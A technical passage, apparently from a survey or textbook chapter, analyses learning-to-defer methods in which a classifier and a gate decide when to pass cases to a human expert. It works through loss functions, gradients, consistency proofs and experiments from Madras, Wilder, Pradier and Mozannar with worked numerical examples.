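With a step size of 1, the logit rises to 0.101 and the deferral probability to 0.525. The loss on this case falls from 0.308 to 0.298.

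The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is largest at $\pi=0.5$, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks as $\pi$ approaches 0 or 1. At $\pi=0.01$ it is about 0.01. Suppose $\pi=0.01$ for an image where the classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01 and the human again gives it 0.9. The difference between the two losses is 4.5, eleven times what it was before, but the gradient is only $-0.045$, less than half its earlier size. The gate is therefore slow to correct a wrong choice once $\pi$ is close to 0 or 1.

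The mixture likelihood's gradient for the gate is $-(h-\pi)$, where $h$ is the human's share according to Bayes' rule. For the undecided gate this is $-0.100$, nearly the same as before. For the confidently mistaken gate, $h$ is 0.476 and the gradient is $-0.466$, about ten times as large as under $L_{\text{Madras}}$.

The loss also trains the classifier, weighting its cross-entropy on each case by $1-\pi(x)$, so a case with a deferral probability of 0.95 has a twentieth of its usual influence on the classifier. In the two-group example, suppose the gate defers group A with probability 0.95 and group B with probability 0.05. Group A makes up 60% of the cases but has a total weight of $0.6\times0.05=0.03$, while group B has $0.4\times0.95=0.38$. The classifier then fits group B, and the team can reach 98% instead of 84%.

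Training can also go wrong because the gate and the classifier reinforce each other. An untrained classifier gives each of two classes a probability of about 0.5, which is a loss of 0.69, and most humans do better than that from the start. The gate then moves towards the human, and the classifier learns more slowly on the cases the gate is shifting away from it. Mozannar and Sontag saw the opposite on CIFAR-10, where their version of the method almost stopped deferring to most of their simulated humans.

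### Sampling and the stopped gradient

During training, Madras and colleagues drew the switch at random once per example instead of computing the average over it. One way to make such a draw is to pick $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set $s=1$ when $a+\log\frac{u}{1-u}$ is positive, which happens with probability exactly $\pi$. The result still jumps, so they used the Concrete relaxation, which replaces the jump with a steep but smooth curve:

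$$\tilde s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(a+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets the steepness of the relaxed switch. For $a=0.101$ and $u=0.7$, the hard switch is 1, and the relaxed one is 0.87 at $\tau=0.5$ and above 0.999 at $\tau=0.1$. A lower temperature brings the relaxed switch closer to the hard one but makes its gradient more erratic.

This loss doesn't require sampling $s$. It is linear in $s$, so replacing $s$ with $\pi$ gives the exact average loss. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the published code does this.

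After training, the system stops deferring at random and instead sends every case with $\pi(x)>0.5$ to the human and keeps the rest. The loss is linear in $\pi$, so rounding $\pi$ up from, say, 0.6 to 1 lowers it further whenever the human's average loss on such cases is smaller than the classifier's. If the gate is on the wrong side of 0.5, rounding increases the loss. For example, with $\pi=0.4$ on images that the human reads better, the random system would defer 40% of them, while the final system defers none. Even a gate that minimises this loss compares log losses rather than chances of being right, and the two comparisons can disagree.

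Another choice concerns the path from the gate back to the classifier. Madras and colleagues let $\pi$ depend on the classifier's output as well as on $x$. A change in the classifier's weights $\theta$ then affects the loss in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{Madras}}=(1-\pi)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell\;+\;(\ell_{\text{hum}}-\ell)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi.$$

The first term improves the classifier's predictions on the cases it is likely to keep. The second changes those predictions to influence the gate. For instance, it may lower the classifier's confidence too far on an image where the human is better, because low confidence makes the gate defer. Madras and colleagues suggest that stopping this second gradient can help the classifier remain a good predictor in its own right.

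Mozannar and Sontag say that stopping the gradient makes the classifier train independently, on ordinary cross-entropy, and that it can no longer adapt to the human. That doesn't follow from the formula, because without the second term the classifier still receives $(1-\pi)\nabla_\theta\ell$, and the weight $1-\pi$ is what made it fit group B in the example above. The loss they write out for the method also puts this weight on the classifier's term. Training would be independent only if the program also dropped the weight when updating the classifier.

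The appendices of the original paper give no further detail about the stopped gradient. Mozannar and Sontag examined the code, so their description may well be true of the program. They also found that the parameter $\gamma_{\text{defer}}$, the fixed penalty for each deferral, works differently in the code than in the paper. As the paper describes the method, however, the classifier does adapt to the human.

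### Two thresholds instead of a trained gate

Madras and colleagues also proposed a simpler version for an existing classifier. With two classes, the classifier outputs a single score, the probability $p_1(x)$ of the positive class. The system answers "negative" if the score is below a threshold $t_0$ and "positive" if it is above a higher threshold $t_1$, and it defers everything in between. They chose the two thresholds on half of the test set, which leaves only the other half for a clean evaluation.

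This resembles Chow's rule, but the band of deferred scores need not be symmetrical around 0.5, and its position depends partly on the human's losses. For example, if the human rarely raises a false alarm but often misses disease, the best band may be lower than for a human with the opposite pattern of errors.

The weakness is that two images with the same score are always either both deferred or both kept. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.6 to two equally common kinds of image and is right on 60% of each, while the human is right on 95% of the first kind and 40% of the second. Deferring both kinds gives 67.5% accuracy, and keeping both gives 60%. A gate that takes the image as input can defer only the first kind, which gives 77.5%.

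Mozannar and Sontag's tests on chest X-rays support this. They compared a threshold on the classifier's confidence, which they treat as the post-hoc method of Madras and colleagues, with the confidence method, which also estimates how reliable the human is on each image. The two performed equally well only when the simulated radiologist was equally accurate on all patients. For every other simulated radiologist, the threshold fell behind Mozannar and Sontag's joint method by roughly twice as much as the confidence method did.

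### Fairness of the final decisions

The title *Predict Responsibly* refers to fairness as much as to accuracy. Madras and colleagues wanted the team's errors to fall equally on two groups of people, such as younger and older patients. Their regulariser, an extra term in the loss, averages the gaps between the groups in the two kinds of error:

$$R=\tfrac12\,\big|\text{FPR}_0-\text{FPR}_1\big|+\tfrac12\,\big|\text{FNR}_0-\text{FNR}_1\big|.$$

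The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that receive a positive answer, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of actual positives that receive a negative one. The subscripts 0 and 1 denote the groups. Training minimises $L_{\text{Madras}}+\alpha R$, where a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to fairness.

$R$ measures the team's final decisions, not the classifier's, so the gate can make the system fairer by changing who decides, without changing the classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the healthy patients in one group and 10% in the other, while the human flags 12% in both. Sending the first group to the human and leaving the second with the classifier shrinks the gap from 10 percentage points to 2.

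A fairness term for each member of the team separately would not be enough. Mozannar and Sontag saw this in their experiment with tweets, where they measured discrimination as the difference in false positive rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. Discrimination was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated human who was equally accurate on both groups of tweets. When the confidence method divided the tweets between the classifier and this human, discrimination rose to about 0.45, roughly double the classifier's. With a different simulated human, whose own discrimination was 0.084, the team's was about 0.15, lower than the classifier's.

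### Experiments with simulated humans

Madras and colleagues tested their method on real records with simulated humans, because data on real decisions are hard to obtain. The system had to predict which criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend, without discriminating by race. For patients in the Heritage Health dataset, it had to predict the Charlson index, a score for additional illnesses, without discriminating by age.

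The experiments simulated three kinds of human, each as a small neural network that received everything the classifier did plus one extra feature. For defendants, this feature was whether the person went on to commit a violent offence, and for patients it was their primary condition group.

| Simulated human | How Madras and colleagues made it | Version of the system shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Trained for accuracy, ignoring fairness | Two thresholds |
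| Biased | Trained with a negative fairness weight, which rewards unequal errors | Two thresholds |
| Inconsistent | Each answer flipped with 30% probability in one subgroup | Trained gate |

The flipped subgroup was younger defendants in COMPAS and men in the health data. With 30% of answers flipped, a human who had been right on 90% of the subgroup would be right on $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=66\%$. As a result, the inconsistent human was less accurate overall than the classifier, despite having an extra feature.

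Learning to defer gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than rejection learning with the accurate and the biased human. The result was clearest with the inconsistent human. Learning to defer was then more accurate than rejection learning at a given rate of deferral, and the best teams beat both the classifier and the human alone. So it was worth keeping a human who was worse than the classifier on average, provided the gate sent them the right cases. The gate tended to defer more in the subgroup where the human was reliable.

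The paper plots the team results as curves and gives no table of accuracies, so it is easier to rank the methods than to tell how large the gains are. It shows results for the trained gate, and thus for the mixture loss, only with the inconsistent human. For the other humans, Madras and colleagues report that the two versions behaved similarly and show only the simpler one. The published evidence that $L_{\text{Madras}}$ trains well therefore comes from two datasets with one kind of simulated human.

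The test conditions also favoured the method. The simulated humans produced probabilities, so the loss could use $q$ directly, which it couldn't do with an ordinary radiologist's report. Human error that varies by age or sex is about the simplest pattern a gate could have to learn. The extra feature in COMPAS is harder to defend, because no judge knows whether a defendant will commit a violent offence. A defendant who does commit one has by definition reoffended, so the feature reveals the label for those defendants.

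The comparison with rejection learning shows that knowing where the human errs helps, but not that one has to train the classifier and the gate together to use that knowledge. The confidence method, which Raghu and colleagues published only in 2019, uses it without joint training.

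## How did Wilder and colleagues change the mixture loss?

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, directly compared joint and separate training, using answers from real volunteers and pathologists instead of simulated humans. They also replaced the weighted sum of two losses used by Madras and colleagues with the loss of a single blended prediction.

### The team's utility

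Wilder and colleagues start from a reward. Let $u(y,\hat y)$ be the utility of the answer $\hat y$ when the correct label is $y$, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every query to the human costs $c$. The system should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,u(y,\hat y(x))+r(x)\,\big(u(y,\hat y(x,m))-c\big)\big].$$

Here $\hat y(x,m)$ is the system's answer after it receives the human's answer $m$. The system can overrule the human, which goes beyond deferral. But training worked better when the system simply passed on the human's answer, so that $\hat y(x,m)=m$. With that choice and the 0-or-1 utility, the expected utility is one minus the system error, minus $c$ times the share of deferred cases. Maximising it is the deferral problem with a fixed penalty per deferral for the human's time.

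### From two losses to one

The most direct way to make this trainable is to replace $r$ with $\pi$ and the utility with a smooth loss $\ell$:

$$L_{\text{sum}}=(1-\pi)\,\ell(y,p)+\pi\,\ell(y,m)+c\,\pi.$$

This is the loss of Madras and colleagues with a penalty for deferring, although Wilder and colleagues derived it themselves and don't cite the earlier paper. They report that it often made training unstable. Their explanation is an intuition: the predictions and the deferral probability may change abruptly between similar inputs, so the training signal changes rapidly too. They give no measurements of the instability. The loss they used instead is

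$$L_{\text{blend}}=\ell\big(y,\;(1-\pi)\,p+\pi\,m\big)+c\,\pi,$$

where $m$ now stands for the human's answer written as a list of probabilities, 1 for the class the human chose and 0 for all the others. The paper allows any standard loss for $\ell$. With cross-entropy, the two forms are

$$L_{\text{sum}}=-(1-\pi)\log p_y-\pi\log\mathbb{1}[m=y]+c\,\pi,$$

$$L_{\text{blend}}=-\log\big[(1-\pi)\,p_y+\pi\,\mathbb{1}[m=y]\big]+c\,\pi.$$

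Apart from the query cost, $L_{\text{blend}}$ is the mixture likelihood $L_{\text{mix}}$. In 1991, Jacobs and colleagues found that $L_{\text{mix}}$ worked better than the weighted sum.

The blend also avoids the infinite loss that $L_{\text{sum}}$ can produce when a human gives only a label. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the gate is at $\pi=0.5$, and there is no query cost. When the human is right, $L_{\text{sum}}$ is 0.26 and $L_{\text{blend}}$ is 0.22. When the human is wrong, $L_{\text{sum}}$ is infinite and $L_{\text{blend}}$ is 1.20. Replacing the infinite loss with a large fixed number could also make training unstable, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

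### How the gradients differ

Ordinary cross-entropy pushes up the score $g_y$ of the correct class with a force of $1-p_y$. Both losses multiply this push by a weight. Under $L_{\text{sum}}$ the weight is $1-\pi$. Under $L_{\text{blend}}$ it is $1-\rho$, where

$$\rho=\frac{\pi\,\mathbb{1}[m=y]}{(1-\pi)\,p_y+\pi\,\mathbb{1}[m=y]}$$

is the human's share by Bayes' rule, as in the original mixture of experts. With $\pi=0.9$ and $p_y=0.6$, the weights on the classifier's update are:

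| | Weighted sum | Blended prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Human wrong | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Wilder and colleagues say a key feature of their loss is that it depends only weakly on the classifier when $\pi$ is close to 1, so the classifier can concentrate on other cases. With cross-entropy, this is true only where the human is right. Where the human is wrong, the loss is $-\log(1-\pi)-\log p_y$, and the classifier's term, $-\log p_y$, keeps its full weight however likely the system is to defer.

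So the blended loss directs the classifier towards the human's mistakes. This does no harm in the two-group example, because the human makes no mistakes on group A. But suppose the human errs on a tenth of group A and the gate defers cases in that group with probability 0.95. If the classifier still predicts 0.5 there, the average weight on group A is 0.12 under the blended loss, compared with 0.05 under the weighted sum. A classifier with little capacity then uses more of it on cases it will almost never decide.

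The gate learns as it does under the mixture likelihood, so it corrects a confident mistake much faster than under the weighted sum. The query cost adds $c\,\pi(1-\pi)$ to the gradient for the gate's logit under both losses, but there it is weighed against log losses rather than errors, so a cost of 0.1 in training isn't equivalent to a tenth of an error. Wilder and colleagues dealt with this by training joint models with a range of weights on the cost and choosing among them afterwards.

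### When to ask the human

After training, Madras and colleagues deferred every case with $\pi>0.5$. Wilder and colleagues call this kind of threshold naive. They imagine instead that the human's label is free. The system could then compute the blend $(1-\pi)p+\pi m$ for every case and answer with its top class. If $\pi$ is larger than anything the classifier contributes, the top class must be the one the human chose. So the system queries the human when

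$$(1-\pi)\,\max_k p_k(x)<\pi.$$

Deferring to the expert requires $\pi$ above one half when the classifier is certain, but only above one third when it gives its top class a probability of 0.5, so the system defers more readily when the classifier is unsure.

A small calculation shows what the rule gains and what it misses. Suppose there are two equally likely classes, the input tells us nothing about which is correct, queries are free, and the human is right with probability $a$ on either class. The best the classifier can do is to give each class 0.5. The average blended loss is then

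$$-a\,\log\frac{1+\pi}{2}-(1-a)\,\log\frac{1-\pi}{2}.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $a(1-\pi)=(1-a)(1+\pi)$, so $\pi=2a-1$ for any human who does at least as well as chance. At this value, the blend assigns probability $a$ to the human's answer. So $\pi$ measures how much weight the human's answer should get in a combined forecast, not the probability that deferring is the right decision.

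| Human's accuracy $a$ | Best $\pi$ | Ask if $\pi>0.5$ | $(1-\pi)\times0.5$ | Run-time rule | Optimal decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | no | 0.40 | no | ask |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | no | 0.30 | ask | ask |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | ask | 0.20 | ask | ask |

At $a=0.7$, the system wrongly fails to ask the human under the simple threshold but correctly asks under the run-time rule. At $a=0.6$, it doesn't ask under either, and guesses at random on cases where the human would have been right 60% of the time. In general, the system asks only humans who are right more than 75% of the time under the simple threshold, or more than two thirds of the time under the run-time rule, although anyone who is right more than half the time would help. These figures come from the formula, not an experiment, and the case is extreme because the classifier does no better than chance.

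The imagined blend would have followed the human even at $a=0.6$, because the classifier's two probabilities cancel out and any positive $\pi$ then determines the result. The run-time rule ignores the probability that the classifier gives to the class the human picks. It consults the human only when the human's answer is sure to win, whatever that answer is, so it leaves out cases where the answer could have changed the outcome.

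Later papers describe the method in ways that blur what was new. Mozannar and Sontag wrote that Wilder and colleagues trained with the loss of Madras and colleagues, which is the form that they tried and dropped. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues placed the paper among the mixture approaches that had failed in experiments, but the only mixture loss among their own baselines was that of Madras and colleagues. Their own proposal gives deferral a score $g_\perp$ next to the class scores. If one writes $\pi$ for the share of $\exp(g_\perp)$ in the sum of all the exponentials, their loss becomes

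$$-2\log\big[(1-\pi)\,p_y+\pi\,\mathbb{1}[m=y]\big],$$

which is exactly twice $L_{\text{blend}}$ at $c=0$. Their rule, to defer when $g_\perp$ is at least as large as every class score, is also the run-time rule apart from ties. The two methods differ in how they parametrise $\pi$, and Mozannar and colleagues add further terms in their experiments, but the verdict on the older paper can't rest on the form of its loss.

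Blending is still used. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies models that first predict intermediate concepts and then derive the label from them. One of its training schemes outputs a weighted sum of the human's and the model's values for each concept. The paper includes this scheme only for comparison, because its own consistency guarantee requires separate training.

### Estimating what an answer is worth

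Wilder and colleagues proposed a second method that doesn't learn a gate directly. It estimates the value of information, the amount by which the human's answer should improve the system's decision. In the version with separate training, it works as follows:

1. Train three networks. The first predicts the label from the image, the second predicts the human's answer from the image, and the third predicts the label from the image and the human's answer together.
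2. Calibrate their outputs by Platt's method, which fits an S-shaped curve to them so that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies.
3. Use the first network to find the answer with the highest expected utility, and record that utility as $u_{\text{no query}}$.
4. For each answer the human might give, use the third network to find the best response to it and the utility of that response. Average these utilities with the second network's probabilities and subtract $c$ to get $u_{\text{query}}$.
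5. Ask the human if $u_{\text{query}}>u_{\text{no query}}$.

Suppose the first network gives an X-ray a 70% chance of pneumonia, so $u_{\text{no query}}=0.7$. The second predicts that the radiologist will say "pneumonia" with probability 0.6. The third puts the probability of pneumonia at 0.9 if the radiologist says "pneumonia" and at 0.4 otherwise. The system would follow the radiologist either way and be right with probability 0.9 or 0.6, so $u_{\text{query}}=0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.6-c=0.78-c$. It should query the radiologist if the query cost $c$ is less than 0.08.

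If the third network still gave pneumonia a probability of 0.55 after the radiologist had said "no pneumonia", the system would overrule the radiologist. An answer that couldn't change the decision would have no value, so the system wouldn't request it. Because the system can overrule the human, the method is more general than deferral, where the human's answer is final.

For joint training, Wilder and colleagues connected the three networks and trained them on the team's loss. They replaced each "best response" by an average over all responses, weighted by the exponentials of their utilities, and turned the final comparison into a soft decision:

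$$\pi=\frac{\exp(u_{\text{query}})}{\exp(u_{\text{query}})+\exp(u_{\text{no query}})}.$$

The loss is again $L_{\text{blend}}$, but the third network's prediction replaces the human's. The calibration curves stay frozen during the gradient steps, and the program refits them at regular intervals.

As printed, the algorithm makes this decision very soft. With two classes and a utility of 1 or 0, both softened utilities lie between 0.50 and 0.73, so $\pi$ always stays between 0.44 and 0.56. In the X-ray example it is 0.51. The classifier still specialises somewhat, because its weight $1-\rho$ also depends on which of the two predictions fits the label better. But a hard case can't reach a deferral probability near 1 during training unless the program rescales the utilities.

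### Galaxies and lymph nodes

The first test used Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. It used 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing, with visual features that earlier researchers had extracted. The human's answer $m$ was one volunteer's label, and $y$ was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers.

The second used CAMELYON16, a collection of microscope slides of lymph nodes from women with a history of breast cancer. The task was to tell whether the cancer had spread. A pathologist with unlimited time supplied $y$, and $m$ came from a panel that worked under realistic time pressure and made mistakes. Only 127 slides had panel answers, so Wilder and colleagues pretrained their models on another 270. A large image network produced a map of likely cancer for each slide, and the models under test received a few features of that map, such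 as the size of the largest suspicious region.

On both tasks they compared separate with joint training, for the gate and for the value-of-information method, at query costs from 0 to 0.2. The measure was total loss, i.e. classification error plus the cost of queries. This is how much joint training reduced it in the value-of-information method:

| Task | Network | Smallest reduction | Average | Largest |
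|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 1 layer | 21.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 layers, 50 hidden units | 2.1% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 layers, 100 hidden units | −1.1% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| CAMELYON16 | 1 layer | −3.1% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 layers, 20 hidden units | 0.3% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 layers, 50 hidden units | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

Joint training did slightly worse than separate training at some query costs, as the negative entries show, although Wilder and colleagues write that the joint models always beat or matched the separate ones.

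The gains shrank as the networks grew, most clearly between one layer and two. The learned gate showed the same pattern on CAMELYON16, where joint training of a two-layer network lowered the loss by up to 15% with 20 hidden units but made no difference with 50. On Galaxy Zoo, however, joint training with the gate lowered the loss by 10–15% with one layer and 29% with two, which the paper reports without comment. This result looks like the exception, since Charusaie and colleagues also found that the benefit of joint training shrinks for more flexible classifiers, in what they later called the first theoretical analysis of that benefit.

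These gains are small in absolute terms. In Wilder and colleagues' plots, the two-layer value-of-information models have a total loss of roughly 0.03 to 0.04 on Galaxy Zoo, so a 9% reduction is about a third of a percentage point. On CAMELYON16, the total loss is around 0.15, so a 2% reduction is 0.3 points. That is less than the 0.8-point change in the error rate from a single changed diagnosis among 127 slides.

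All the differences on Galaxy Zoo were statistically significant, as were those for the learned gate on CAMELYON16 (p < 0.001). Some of the differences for the value-of-information method on CAMELYON16 were not. Wilder and colleagues say the larger of these approach significance, but their example is p < 0.15, which would usually count as no evidence either way.

The joint models also had an advantage in how they were picked. For each query cost, the plots show the trained version with the lowest total loss, out of several. The paper doesn't mention using separate data to choose it, and the best of several runs tends to look good partly by luck.

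In a further test on CAMELYON16, a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm. The two-layer models had tied when errors counted equally. With the unequal weighting, joint training lowered the loss by up to 10% for the learned gate and, according to the text, by up to 4.8% for the value-of-information method. The paper's table gives that 4.8% for the network with 20 hidden units and a maximum of 2.3% for the one with 50. The average gain rose from almost nothing to 1.7% with 50 units, but hardly changed with 20, going from 1.8% to 1.9%. Weighting errors unequally might help by giving the classifier another reason to choose which mistakes to avoid, but on 127 slides the effect is too small to be sure of.

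### Where the errors moved

The classifier's mistakes are the clearest sign that joint training changed it. On Galaxy Zoo, with a query cost of 0.1, the joint system sent volunteers fewer galaxies from the most common class, which made up over 70% of the images and was easy for the classifier. It sent them more from the classes that were hard for the classifier. The team of classifier and volunteers made fewer errors on the second and third classes and no more on the first. On the third class, the jointly trained classifier alone was worse than the separately trained one, yet the team was better. Wilder and colleagues note that the small rise in queries can't explain all of the improvement.

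On CAMELYON16, they fitted a small decision tree to the pathologists' errors and found that over 68% of those errors fell in a region with only 10% of the slides. The separately trained model had an error rate of 29% in that region, and the joint model made no errors there. However, the joint model made more errors in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect. The blended loss should encourage this tradeoff, because it trains the classifier at full or nearly full weight where the human is wrong. But the first region holds about 13 slides, so the improvement there amounts to about four diagnoses, and the overall loss fell by 2%.

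### A mixture that prefers the human

Query costs make a system use the human less. In *Preferential Mixture-of-Experts*, Pradier, Zazo and colleagues (2021) instead wanted a system that follows human expertise as often as possible and departs from it only where a trained model does better. They argue that medical guidelines often have benefits that the training objective leaves out, such as safety or fewer side effects.

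The "human" in Pradier and colleagues' method is a fixed set of guideline rules that a computer can apply to the input. The rules use no information beyond that input and take up no one's time. If only past decisions exist, Pradier and colleagues suggest training a classifier to imitate them, which would lose whatever the doctors knew beyond the recorded data. The prediction is the blend $(1-\pi)p+\pi m$, where $m$ is the rules' answer, and the classifier decides alone when no rule applies.

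Training has two stages. The first minimises the cross-entropy of the blend, plus a penalty that keeps most of the gate's weights at zero so that doctors can read it. Call the loss it reaches $L^*$. The second stage is a game between two players:

$$\text{gate:}\;\; \min\; -\sum_i\log\pi(x_i)\;\;\text{subject to}\;\; L\le(1+\varepsilon)\,L^*,\qquad\quad \text{classifier:}\;\; \min\; L.$$

Wilder and colleagues train the gate to raise $\pi$ everywhere while keeping the loss within a margin of what the first stage achieved. They set $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the loss may rise by at most 10%. One of their two algorithms combines both aims in a single objective, with a barrier that grows steeply near the limit. The other alternates gradient steps and moves the gate back whenever the loss exceeds the limit.

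They prove that the alternating algorithm converges to an equilibrium of the game, assuming each player's problem is convex and so has no false minima. They say logistic models satisfy this, but the blended loss isn't convex in the gate's logit. If a rule is right and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, raising the logit from −4 to −3 lowers the loss by 0.03, and raising it from −3 to −2 lowers it by 0.07. If the loss were convex, the second step couldn't lower it by more than the first. The proof therefore doesn't cover the models they tested. They do warn that mixtures are prone to local optima, and advise running the training from several starting points.

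The first application was to predict whether a new HIV treatment would suppress the virus for at least 40 days. The data covered 36,780 patients who had had at least three earlier treatments, with 384 features per patient. The table gives the AUC and the average weight on the rules. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. Pradier and colleagues call the average weight on the rules "coverage", which is the opposite of the term's usual meaning.

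| Method | AUC | Average weight on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.64 | 0% |
| Mozannar and Sontag | 0.66 | 57% |
| Blended mixture, first stage only | 0.69 | 53% |
| Madras and colleagues | 0.71 | 54% |
| Preferential mixture, barrier | 0.74 | 62% |
| Preferential mixture, alternating | 0.74 | 63% |

Both older mixture methods did better here than Mozannar and Sontag's consistent loss, although the interval for that loss, 0.62 to 0.69, slightly overlaps the 0.68 to 0.72 of Madras and colleagues. The comparison covers one dataset and uses rules in place of a human, but it is a published case in which the mixture approach didn't fail.

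Surprisingly, the preferential version beats the first stage, even though its extra aim is to use the rules more, not to predict better. A perfectly trained first stage would have the lowest possible training loss, which the second stage could match but not beat. Either the preference for the rules reduces overfitting, or the first stage stopped at a poor solution and the second stage continued training from there.

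The second application used 1,680 features to predict which of 3,865 patients with depression would receive an antipsychotic. The rules predicted a prescription for patients with anxiety or insomnia and none for overweight patients, and they were right only 49.87% of the time. The preferential mixture raised the average weight on the rules from 31% to between 45% and 48%. Its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.71 for the first stage and 0.70 for the classifier alone. Pradier and colleagues couldn't get either learning-to-defer method to train properly on these data, and suspected that the large number of features was the cause.

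They also examined the gate's weights to learn when doctors should trust the rules. For HIV, they point to patients with additional conditions, such as lipodystrophy, a change in body fat. The average weight on lipodystrophy was 0.0012 with a spread of 0.007 across ten training runs, so even its sign is uncertain. The weight on CD4 immune cell count is better supported, at 0.036 with a spread of 0.022.

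## Does the mixture loss reward the right deferrals?

Minimising a loss can still produce a bad team if the pair that minimises it isn't the pair with the lowest system error. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proved that the exact minimiser of a multiclass mixture loss can defer the wrong cases. They also proved that minimising this loss leads to a perfect team when the chosen set of models contains one.

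### A version for many classes

Mozannar and Sontag use the 0-1 error for the human and cross-entropy for the classifier, which avoids the infinite losses that a human who gives only labels can cause:

$$L_{\text{MS}}=(1-\pi(x))\,\big(-\log p_y(x)\big)+\pi(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y].$$

(Their paper writes $L_{\text{mix}}$ for this loss, a symbol that here already stands for the mixture likelihood.) The rejector computes one score for keeping the case, $r_0(x)$, and one for deferring it, $r_1(x)$. The deferral probability is

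$$\pi(x)=\frac{\exp(r_1(x))}{\exp(r_0(x))+\exp(r_1(x))},$$

and after training the system follows the higher score. Only the difference $r_1-r_0$ matters, so this is the same gate as before with the logit $a=r_1-r_0$.

The two terms are on different scales. The human's term averages to an error rate, which can't exceed 1, while the classifier's term has no upper limit and is positive even when the classifier is right. For example, a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 answers correctly but has a loss of 0.51, slightly more than the average loss of a human who is wrong half the time.

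### The ideal classifier and the ideal rejector

Consistency is about the exact minimiser over all functions, with unlimited data. Every image $x$ can then have its own probabilities $p_k$ and its own $\pi$, so we can minimise the loss for each image separately. Write $e(x)=P(m\neq y\mid x)$ for the human's error rate on images like $x$. Averaged over the labels and human answers that can occur with $x$, the loss is

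$$(1-\pi)\Big[-\sum_k\eta_k\log p_k\Big]+\pi\,e.$$

Start with the classifier. For any $\pi$ below 1, the best probabilities $p_k$ are those that minimise the bracket, which we can split into two sums:

$$-\sum_k\eta_k\log p_k=\underbrace{-\sum_k\eta_k\log\eta_k}_{H(x)}+\sum_k\eta_k\log\frac{\eta_k}{p_k}.$$

The quantity $H(x)$ is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain the label is given the image. It is 0 when one class is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The classifier can't change it. The remaining sum is never negative, because $\log t\le t-1$ implies

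$$\sum_k\eta_k\log\frac{p_k}{\eta_k}\;\le\;\sum_k(p_k-\eta_k)\;\le\;0,$$

where the sums run over the classes that can occur. It is zero when $p_k=\eta_k$ for every class. The ideal classifier therefore outputs the true class probabilities and predicts the likeliest class, exactly as the optimal rule requires.

The rejector is where the loss goes wrong. With the ideal classifier in place, the average loss on the image is

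$$(1-\pi)\,H(x)+\pi\,e(x).$$

This is a straight line in $\pi$, so its lowest point is at one of the two ends (which finite scores can approach but not reach). If $e(x)$ is below $H(x)$, the best $\pi$ is 1, and if $e(x)$ is above $H(x)$, the best $\pi$ is 0. Compare the resulting rule with the optimal one:

$$\text{mixture loss: defer when } e(x)\le H(x),\qquad \text{optimal: defer when } e(x)\le 1-\max_k\eta_k(x).$$

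The system should defer when the expert's error rate on an input is lower than the classifier's. Minimizing the mixture loss instead makes it defer when the expert's error rate is lower than the entropy of the label given that input. The two rules can give different decisions, so the mixture loss isn't consistent.

### Too many deferrals

Take an image with two possible classes, one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The classifier errs on 10% of such images. The entropy is

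$$-0.9\log0.9-0.1\log0.1=0.325.$$

If the human errs on 20% of these images, the minimiser of the mixture loss defers to the human, because 0.2 is less than 0.325. Deferring doubles the error rate on these images from the classifier's 10%.

For two classes, the entropy exceeds the classifier's error rate by the following factors:

| Classifier's error rate | Entropy | Entropy divided by error rate |
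|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.199 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 0.500 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.611 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 1.4 |

The relative mismatch is largest where the classifier is most reliable. When the classifier is right 80% of the time, the entropy is just above 0.5, so the minimiser would defer to an expert who is right only half the time.

The mismatch can cancel the whole benefit of deferral. In the X-ray example from the beginning, the classifier errs on 5% of the common cases and the human on 15%. The system should keep these cases, but the entropy is 0.199, so the minimiser defers them. It also defers the rare cases, correctly, because the human's 10% error rate there is far below the entropy of 0.611. The human then decides everything, and the team is right on 87% of cases instead of 93%. (This assumes, as before, that the images within each group are equally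 hard, and also that no better classifier exists.)

The errors always go in this direction. The entropy is an average of the values $-\log\eta_k$, weighted by $\eta_k$, and none of those values is smaller than the one for the likeliest class. Since $-\log t\ge 1-t$ for every positive $t$, it follows that

$$H(x)\;\ge\;-\log\max_k\eta_k(x)\;\ge\;1-\max_k\eta_k(x).$$

Whenever the human's error rate is low enough for the optimal rule to defer, it is also below the entropy. So the only mistakes the exact minimiser of this version makes are unnecessary deferrals. The trained systems that almost stopped deferring on CIFAR-10 had the opposite problem.

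More classes can make the mismatch worse. The optimal rule uses only the highest class probability, but the entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. Suppose the likeliest of ten classes has probability 0.7. If a single other class has the remaining 0.3, the entropy is 0.61. If the other nine classes share it equally, the entropy is 1.27. A human's error rate cannot exceed 1, so in the second case the minimiser defers even to a human who is always wrong, although the classifier would be right 70% of the time.

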